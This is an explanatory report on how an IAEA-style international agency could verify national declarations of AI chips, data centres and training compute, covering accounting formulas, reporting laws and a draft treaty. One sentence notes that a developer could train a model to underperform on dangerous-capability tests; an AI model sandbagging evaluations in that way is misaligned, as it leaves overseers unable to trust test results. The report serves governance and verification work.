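# How an International AI Agency Could Verify What Countries Declare About AI Compute and Training

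## What the agency would have to check, and how the IAEA does it for nuclear material

Under one proposal, an international agency would check whether countries keep to agreed rules on building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Each country would send the agency a declaration of the AI computing equipment on its territory and what its government and companies do with it. The agency would then check that the declaration is correct (what it states is true) and complete (nothing that belongs in it is missing). Both tests come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the IAEA's system as the model that people cite most often for international AI governance.

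No agency like the IAEA exists for AI, as Krawec points out in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Any treaty rule that such an agency might verify is therefore hypothetical, even if its full wording has been drafted. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require AI hardware to stay switched off where nobody can verify its use.

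### Chips, data centres and compute

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers count its work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Examples are easier to follow with a round-numbered "reference chip" that can do 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed and reaches 40% of that in practice, since chips lose time waiting for data. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the reference chip delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A chip-day is one chip available for one day. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

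A data centre is a facility that houses such chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A group of linked chips is called a cluster, and one data centre can hold several, with different owners or users. Large sites are hard to hide. Satellites can identify them mostly by their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like any other building.

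Training produces an AI model. Chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs improve. Running the trained model on new inputs, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. The same chips can usually do either job, and the two are getting harder to tell apart because developers increasingly run one model to generate training data for another.

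Only the largest of these activities are candidates for international verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and has not been formally peer reviewed. Running 5,000 reference chips for 90 days, for example, amounts to 450,000 chip-days, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The definition is deliberately loose because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time, so there is no natural cutoff.

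Compute, meaning the amount of calculation used or available for AI, is the usual thing to monitor because the alternatives are worse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for choosing it:

- Frontier models need it in bulk, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It takes up physical space, which makes it detectable.
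- Governments can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm.
- Inspectors can measure it.
- Few companies control it, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The concentration extends further up the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines used to print the most advanced circuits. Baker and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing compute with the other things a developer needs. Algorithms for large-scale AI are about as specialised as the chips but fit on a storage drive. Electricity leaves a large physical trace but has countless other uses, so accounting for all of it would mean prying into activities unrelated to AI. Skilled staff fall in between.

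A standing objection is that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. A limit on training FLOP applies to models trained with a lot of compute, but such a model may be harmless while one trained with less is not. Baker and colleagues accept this and treat writing rules that track actual harm as a separate, unsolved problem. They also concede that a frontier model, once trained, may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that once a developer releases a model's weights, others can copy them freely, which has no direct parallel with nuclear material.

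Compute becomes a worse proxy for dangerous capabilities over time. Chips get faster and more numerous, and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so the compute required for a given capability may fall. Lowering the threshold to keep up would eventually cover consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100 chips, so a rule on tens of AI chips would reach into shops and homes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the threshold drops, searching for hidden sites will become unworkable well before monitoring known ones does. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever. Tracking compute could plausibly let an agency watch the most advanced systems long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences.

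### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA calls its whole system of declarations, measurements, inspections and analysis "safeguards". The system focuses on uranium and plutonium for much the same reason that AI proposals focus on chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are comparatively simple. The material is also rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track.

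The process begins with a declaration, in which countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 without nuclear weapons must report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. Each facility counts and measures its material and lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of each item. Countries also submit the design of a new facility as soon as their authorities decide to build it, so that inspectors can visit during construction and check whether the building matches the design.

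Inspectors then check the declaration on site. They compare the operator's records with the country's reports, measure the material themselves, and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared activities. Between visits, tamper-proof seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The IAEA's overview of safeguards describes several kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections typically verify a country's first report. Routine inspections, the most common kind, follow a schedule or come at short notice. The IAEA can also carry out a special inspection if it considers the country's information, including its explanations, inadequate.

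Analysts in Vienna compare three streams of information. The first comes from the country itself, and the second from the IAEA's own inspections and measurements. The third covers everything else: news reports, scientific papers, the IAEA's databases and information that countries volunteer about each other. Krawec, whose study describes this process in detail, attributes the system's strength to this comparison. Suppose a trade record shows a shipment of specialised equipment to a country that has declared no facility able to use it. The record proves nothing by itself, but analysts can ask the country about it, and it may point to a place to visit. They repeat the evaluation for each country about once a year.

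The inspectorate reports the facts, and the Board of Governors, made up of member countries, decides whether they amount to non-compliance. The Board can also refer a case to the United Nations Security Council. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance, according to a later Board resolution (IAEA, 2026). The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, its first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

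The IAEA cannot enforce anything itself and relies on the consent of the countries it inspects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any AI counterpart would face the same constraint. Countries accept nuclear safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement would need to offer them a comparable reason to join.

### Comprehensive agreements and the Additional Protocol

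Two legal documents determine how much the IAEA can see in most countries. The basic one is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons. It covers all of a country's nuclear material, but the methods it authorises deal mainly with material the country has declared. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", the places in a facility through which nuclear material is expected to flow.

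Baker recounts that the older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite regular inspections. After the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991, governments began strengthening the system, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, a supplement that a country can add to its safeguards agreement.

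The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and to all buildings on a nuclear site. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but this can drop to two hours when inspectors are already visiting the site for another purpose. Countries must also report on their fuel-cycle research and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The IAEA may take environmental samples outside declared locations.

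Completeness is much harder for the IAEA to establish than correctness, even with decades of practice and a material that emits radiation. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, it can conclude that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. With an Additional Protocol, it can also draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country has done so, though only after an evaluation that may take years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating another 63 that had both documents in force.

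Even so, the track record is good. Baker found no known major failure of the combined system as of 2023, although that excludes any violations nobody has discovered.

The IAEA has never applied its full system to the countries whose compliance an AI agency would most need to verify. The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have only "voluntary offer" agreements, as the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* sets out, and they may choose which measures of the Additional Protocol to accept. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China because they lead in AI.

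### The four checks

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure the isotopes in a sample. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent, and that an "IAEA for AI" that ignores this would copy the institution without the measurements that make it credible. The objection is right about capabilities but applies less to chips, which inspectors can count. How chips are used is harder to verify, because a chip looks the same whether it spent the past month training a banned model or forecasting the weather. The agency therefore could not determine from an inventory alone whether a country had complied.

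Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's two tests to deal with this. Their framework has four checks.

| What the agency must establish | Example of a violation that the check should catch | IAEA origin |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses really happened as declared | A developer declares one training run and carries out another on the same chips | Correctness |
| Declared uses obey the rules | A company openly declares a model release that lacked a required approval | None; added for AI |
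| Declared data centres have no undeclared use | Chips that the operator reports as idle run a secret job | Completeness |
| No data centre is undeclared | A company installs a cluster in a disused factory and reports nothing | Completeness |

The agency would have to check that declared activities follow the rules, because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. For example, a developer might truthfully report training data that contain prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody looks closely. The check for undeclared data centres would also cover secret clusters inside known data centres and large numbers of chips that one owner has scattered over many small sites.

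If a country passes all four checks, every large-scale use of AI compute there complies with the rules. Any such use must have taken place in a declared data centre, because there are no undeclared ones. It must also appear in the declaration, because declared data centres have no undeclared use. The declaration describes it accurately, and what the declaration describes obeys the rules.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in this argument, which is that small violations can add up. Suppose the agency looks only for undeclared activity of at least 450,000 chip-days, the size of the earlier example. A country could take 250,000 chip-days from the slack in its declared data centres and another 250,000 from a hidden one. Each amount is too small to count, but together they make 500,000. The proposed remedy is a safety margin. If each of the two checks looks for anything above 225,000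 chip-days, half the limit, both amounts are large enough to count, and two amounts below that figure cannot add up to a full violation. If a violation could be spread over more checks, the margin would have to be wider, and lower thresholds require more precise measurements.

Although the logic is exact, real checks are imperfect, and a verifier might have to settle for, say, 90% confidence. A cheating government needs to defeat only one of the four checks, so strong results on three provide little assurance if the fourth is weak.

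Some rules would need only part of the framework. To verify a cap on how many chips a country may own, the agency could collect declarations of ownership and look for undeclared clusters, without checking what the chips were doing. To verify that a company runs the model it claims to offer its customers, the agency would only need to check that declared uses happened. Rules against certain uses of large-scale compute, such as a ban on training certain models, are harder to verify because the agency would need an account of everything the country does with that compute.

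### Which IAEA tools have a counterpart for AI

Krawec starts from the tools the IAEA already has rather than from what an AI agency would have to establish. She lists 24 tools used by the IAEA's Department of Safeguards and looks for an AI version of each. She takes no side on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI", but she objects that critics usually reject the idea by looking only at the organisation as a whole. They overlook the individual tools, several of which do not depend on measuring radioactivity.

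She sorted the tools by the three information streams, recorded the purpose and technical details of each, and matched it to possible counterparts for model development and for compute. She then considered four kinds of feasibility: technical (how complex the tool would be to build), institutional (whether one actor could develop it alone or many countries would have to cooperate), political (who would be willing and able to introduce it), and temporal (whether introducing it would take a year or decades). She discussed three of the tools at length and gave each an overall rating.

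The IAEA's Open Source Information System is a database that searches the web for nuclear-related news, papers, announcements and social media posts. It refreshes twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts confirm or discard the entries by hand, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model releases, patents, company disclosures and chip shipping information. The system receives a high rating mainly because a research group could build the AI version without anyone's permission.

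Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Countries can give the IAEA more information than the rules require, such as details of uranium ore exports, or report quarterly or monthly when only annual reports are required. Krawec sees an early counterpart in the system cards that AI companies publish to describe new models' capabilities and risks. Companies could add incident reports and specific results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But all of this depends on the companies' goodwill, and they have little reason to disclose what they want to hide.

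The physical inventory listing is the itemised account of nuclear material at a facility. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential hardware report for each data centre, covering chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound, but it gets a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand the report, and no such body exists.

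These ratings are one researcher's judgement of what people could do soon without an agency. A ranking by usefulness to an existing agency would be closer to the reverse. A public database can supply leads but cannot show that a country has declared everything, and voluntary reports are weakest for the countries that others most suspect. The agency would compare other evidence against the compulsory inventory, and the main obstacle to that inventory would disappear once countries agreed to set up the agency.

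## Choosing what countries must declare

A declaration is a list of variables, which are the quantities or facts that a country must report, such as the number of chips at a site. The choice of variables limits what the agency can do later. Inspectors can compare a declared figure with what they find, but a country that never had to report something has not broken any rule by leaving it out. However, each added variable makes more work for the companies that collect the figures and the agency that checks them, and reveals more about a country's industry.

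### Four tests for a variable

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argue that a good indicator for AI regulators is measurable before a model's release, resists gaming, and keeps working as the technology changes. An agency could turn this into four questions:

- Does the variable bear on the risk that led countries to make the agreement?
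- Can the agency check it without taking the country's word for it?
- How easily can a country or company game it, by changing the figure without changing what it does?
- How soon does it go out of date?

The table applies these questions to seven candidates. The entries are rough judgements, and some would change with better inspection technology.

| Variable | Bearing on the risk | Independent checking | Ease of gaming | Goes out of date |
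|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Indirect: they cap what a country can train or run | Good: inspectors can count chips and compare sales records | Moderate: an owner can hide chips or report them as scrapped | Within months, as deliveries arrive |
| Site locations and power | Indirect | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Moderate: an owner can spread chips over small sites | Slowly, though the chips inside change faster |
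| Chip transfers | Indirect | Good: sender and receiver both report | Moderate: smugglers and shell companies | At once, so countries must report each transfer |
| Training runs above a threshold | Closer, but imperfect | Fair: the figure must fit the chips and the time | Moderate: a developer can split or relabel a run | Within a year or two, as algorithms improve |
| Purpose of use | Direct, if the agreement bans certain uses | Poor | Very easy: a developer can write anything | Overnight |
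| Evaluation results | Direct | Poor, unless the agency can repeat the tests on the same model | Easy: a developer can choose flattering tests | With each new model version or test |
| Model weights and code | Direct, once someone tests them | Good with access, otherwise none | Moderate: a developer can present a different model | With each update |

The variables that are easiest to check tend to be the least informative about danger. A stock of 50,000 chips limits what a country could train, but the agency could not tell from the number alone how the country uses them. A model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities are more directly relevant, but the developer runs the tests and could train the model to do badly on them. The agency would therefore need declarations of both hardware and use. It could verify the hardware figures first and then check whether the claims about use are consistent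 with them, since a declared training run has to be possible on the declared chips.

On its own, purpose of use is the least useful thing for countries to declare, because "drug discovery" could truthfully describe a model that is just as good at designing toxins. It may still be worth asking for, because inspectors would know what to expect, and the agency could object to a specific claim if the answer were false.

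Weights and code are at the other extreme. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying most rules on AI involves identifying the models, data and code that a developer used so that someone can test them. However, these are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. A developer could declare them without handing them over, by keeping the files and giving inspectors supervised access.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

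Existing laws rely on training compute more than on any other variable. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to calculate it, from the model's design and from the hardware.

The design method uses the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the chips first calculate the model's prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. They then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

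training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware method multiplies four other quantities:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. If the developer trained the same model on 20,000 reference chips for 52 days, the calculation is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (52 × 86,400), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP again.

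Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of similar size. Erben and colleagues estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple design formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed version, a difference of about 6%. They also found that the design and hardware methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with both estimates.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures. Comparing them can expose a false declaration. Suppose the developer in the example wants to appear to be below a limit of 10^25 FLOP. It declares 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which lowers the design figure to 9.6 × 10^24. If it reports the chips and days truthfully, the declaration implies a utilisation of about 11%, whereas training language models typically achieves between 20% and 60%. An inspector would want an explanation for the low utilisation.

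The developer could make the figures match by claiming that the run took only 14 days. It would then have to explain what 20,000 chips did during the other 38 days, and the site's electricity records would have to support that explanation. If each chip needs about 1 kilowatt including cooling, 52 days of training uses about 25 gigawatt-hours, while 14 days uses less than 7. The developer would have to falsify another number to support each false one, and some of the records belong to other companies.

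Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. High performance could only be a reason to ask questions, because the developer may have lied about the compute or may have found a better algorithm.

The comparison will not catch a developer that invents a complete and consistent set of records, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out requires access to the hardware. Small lies are also hard to detect because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. A developer could declare a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.5 × 10^24 and attribute the difference to the estimation method.

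Two of their suggestions are too lenient for an agency that has to expect cheating. First, they give a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as an example of evidence of non-compliance, but the false token count above produces a gap of less than fourfold. It would be better for the agency to start asking questions when the gap exceeds twofold. Second, they would compare the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) with the threshold, which evens out honest errors but rewards a developer for understating either figure. Using the higher estimate instead would remove that reward.

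### What the formulas leave out

The design formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model activated 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. Declarations would therefore have to state the number of active parameters, which inspectors cannot work out from the size of the model's files.

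The hardware formula has a similar weakness. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and halving the bits in each number typically doubles their peak speed. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but declared 16-bit ones would roughly halve its declared compute, so the declaration has to include the number format.

The design formula also fits pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, better than later stages. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computation, but the formula covers only the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move in its practice games and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning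 would miss more than 99% of the total. The missed share is smaller for language models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training.

The hardware method automatically includes these attempts if they ran on the declared chips. It misses work done elsewhere, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model to produce or grade training data.

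Any definition must also specify which computation counts toward a model's total. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the model's parameters or produces training inputs specific to the model in its current state. They would leave out computation used for abandoned experiments or for generating synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data. To save paperwork, developers could skip detailed tracking of minor steps that together make up less than 20% of the total.

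These exclusions are reasonable for a regulator that wants a rough ranking of models, but a cheating country could use them to hide compute. In the example run, 20% is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a substantial model. Building a mixture of experts out of existing models raises the same problem. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest of those models, and they concede that developers could use this to hide compute. Under that rule, ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each could be combined into one that still counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An agency could reduce the problem by asking countries to declare both the compute behind each large model and the total compute used at each site for any purpose.

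Neither formula counts compute used after training. Reasoning models give better answers when they generate more text before responding, which uses more compute at run time. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for the dense example model. Letting that model reason for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 multiplies the compute per answer by about 100, but its declared training compute stays at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If run-time compute is relevant to the agreement, the declaration needs a separate entry for it.

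Some improvements to a model take too little compute for any threshold to catch. The research institute AllenAI put its model Tülu 405B through a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 14 reference chip-days. The gain was modest, but they warn that similar methods can greatly improve specific abilities, including some that matter for safety.

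### What developers already have to report

National or regional laws already require some companies to report on the AI models they develop. A country that joined an agreement could build on these laws to collect the information for its declaration.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties on compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will, and must provide evidence. Erben and colleagues think developers know with enough certainty that they will meet the threshold once they have committed chips to the training run, typically days or weeks before it starts. They suggest that the notification include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the planned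 duration.

The Act also requires most developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, to document their training compute, training time and energy use. The Commission's AI Office can request these documents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their obligations and includes a standard documentation form. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk.

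California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the main duties are to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

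New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services by that date. The portal is already open. Developers will then have 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents, and large developers will also have to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training.

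An agency could not simply collect what these laws produce, because none of the three requires an inventory of chips or data centres. The two American state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. In New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement with details such as office addresses, major owners and a contact person, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, came closer to an inventory by requiring companies to report the location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to 100,000 reference chips.

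The revenue test would not work internationally either. New York first defined large developers by compute, then switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But government laboratories and military projects, which are among the developers other countries would most want to know about, may have no revenue.

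### Declarations under a proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, goes much further in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its thresholds are low because nobody knows how much compute building such AI would take.

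| Training compute | Rule | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft | The country must report the run in advance and obtain approval |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft, for further training of existing models | The run is banned |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft, for all training | The run is banned |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer must notify the Commission |
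| 10^26 FLOP | California, and New York from 2027 | The developer has transparency and incident-reporting duties |

The example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be too small for the American state laws to cover, would require notification in the EU, and would be 36 times the limit in MIRI's draft.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the country would have to give the verifying body supervised access to all training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. The run could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The FLOP count would be the higher of 16-bit equivalents and total operations in the format used, so that developers could not gain by their choice of number format.

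The hardware rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Measuring capacity instead of counting chips keeps the rule useful as chips get faster. Chips count as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have fast enough network links, so an owner could not escape the rule just by splitting a cluster between buildings.

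Countries would have 120 days to register all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their connections, and serial numbers where available. Countries would have to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the verifying body had certified their destruction, which would make it harder for a country to report working chips as scrap and then use them elsewhere.

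The chip threshold is low enough that a banned training run would be impractical on a small, unregistered cluster, although the owner could still carry out a run that needs approval. MIRI's draft estimates that 16 H100s, running at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval, but two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban.

Detecting omissions at this scale would be much harder than requiring declarations. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 reference chip-days and one of 10^22 FLOP takes about 290, compared with 450,000 in the earlier example of large-scale use. The draft says that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and it discusses an alternative in which countries would register sites with more than 100,000 chips first and smaller ones later. An agency could reasonably ask for declarations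 below the level at which it can detect omissions, because honest countries would still comply, but it should not certify that such declarations are complete.

### Why thresholds decay and who should revise them

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful every year because algorithms keep improving. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and 1.2 × 10^23 in four. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The draft would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs, and it presents this intrusive restriction on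 research as necessary.

Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute, so the number of models above a fixed threshold grows. Erben and colleagues report that, under aggressive projections, hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, more than a regulator could examine closely.

One of these trends is a reason to lower the threshold and the other to raise it, so the right revision depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They add that a once-risky capability may become less worrying as society builds defences. MIRI wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach altogether, which requires a low threshold that can fall further. Countries would have to settle this disagreement before giving an expert board useful instructions.

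Numerical thresholds are poorly suited to treaty text because it is slow to amend. If an amendment took two years to negotiate and ratify, a threefold annual improvement would make its threshold nine times too high by the time the amendment took effect. The treaty could instead list the kinds of information that countries must declare and the reasons for collecting them, while a technical annex set the thresholds, units and chip definitions. A standing board of experts could then propose changes to the annex. Similarly, the IAEA's Board of Governors can amend the lists of activities and equipment annexed to the Additional Protocol on expert advice, without asking each country to ratify the change.

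In MIRI's draft, a technical body proposes changes, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve them by consensus. The technical body's director can change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 countries that can approve such changes by majority vote.

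Consensus would let the United States or China block a change that hurt its own developers. Majority voting would avoid this, but if either country were outvoted, it might leave, and the agreement would not survive its departure. Consensus is therefore probably more realistic, and the 30-day emergency power would partly remedy delay.

Thresholds could instead be adjusted automatically, for example by setting them at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Under an international agreement, a country could announce an enormous run to exempt many smaller ones. Such a rule also does not account for improvements in algorithms.

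Scheduled reviews are more predictable, although developers can time their runs around them. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body and suggest formal reviews twice a year. Since training typically takes two to six months, they also recommend publishing the expected range of future thresholds so that a change does not surprise developers mid-run.

### What voluntary reporting adds

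Countries and companies could also report more than the list requires. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could ask their cloud providers to send usage data to the regulator as proof of compliance. Providers already collect much of this data, including which hardware a customer had and for how long, for billing and performance monitoring. The data is better evidence than the developer's own account, but this advantage is smaller when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

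Voluntary reports could also test new variables. Suppose a few countries reported the compute they use to run large models, as well as the compute they use for training. After a year, the expert board could see whether the countries had measured the new variable the same way and whether inspectors could check the figures. The board could then decide whether to propose a rule that would require countries to report it.

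A country under suspicion might also volunteer records to settle a specific question quickly, such as how long a training run lasted, but it would choose which records to share.

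## Counting declared chips: ledgers, seals and inspections

The agency could not judge how a country uses its chips without knowing how many it has. Inspectors would therefore begin by confirming that the declared chips exist and stay at their declared sites. The IAEA does this for uranium and plutonium with a form of bookkeeping called nuclear material accountancy, and much of the method also applies to chips.

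### How the IAEA balances its books

The IAEA keeps a separate account for each "material balance area", a facility or part of one where inspectors can track everything that enters, leaves or stays. At the end of an accounting period, inspectors compare the stock on hand with the amount that should be there according to the records. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

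material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

A gap between the records and the material on hand can mean different things depending on the material's form. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies one by one, so the gap should be zero, and any other result suggests a problem such as an accounting mistake. Some gap is normal for powders and liquids because no measurement is exact. If a plant processed 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, a loss of 10 kg could pass as measurement error.

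The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon components, assuming everything else is ready.

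| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | As for the metals | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

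The conversion time helps set the timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should be able to detect a sudden loss of one significant quantity. Plutonium metal needs more frequent checks than reactor-grade uranium because a country could use it in a weapon sooner. Inspectors can make interim checks between full inventories to meet the timeliness goal.

### A balance for chips

The same equation works for a country's AI chips. Suppose a hypothetical country declares the following for one year:

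| Entry | Reference chips |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 400,000 |
| Received | + 150,000 |
| Exported | − 20,000 |
| Retired | − 10,000 |
| Stock that should be there | 520,000 |
| Stock that inspectors count | 508,000 |
| Missing | 12,000 |

Chips can be counted individually, like nuclear fuel assemblies, so the gap should be zero. Here, 12,000 chips are missing, or 2.3% of the stock. At 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, they could perform about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than it took to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

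Finding fewer chips than a country declared does not prove a violation. The chips might be in transit or at a repair shop, or the country might have entered one delivery twice. Inspectors would ask for the serial numbers of the missing chips and try to trace them.

A balance without a gap does not prove compliance either. The country could hide the 12,000 chips by reporting 22,000 as retired instead of 10,000, or by reporting only 138,000 as received. The IAEA lists both methods among the known ways to conceal missing material, along with borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies.

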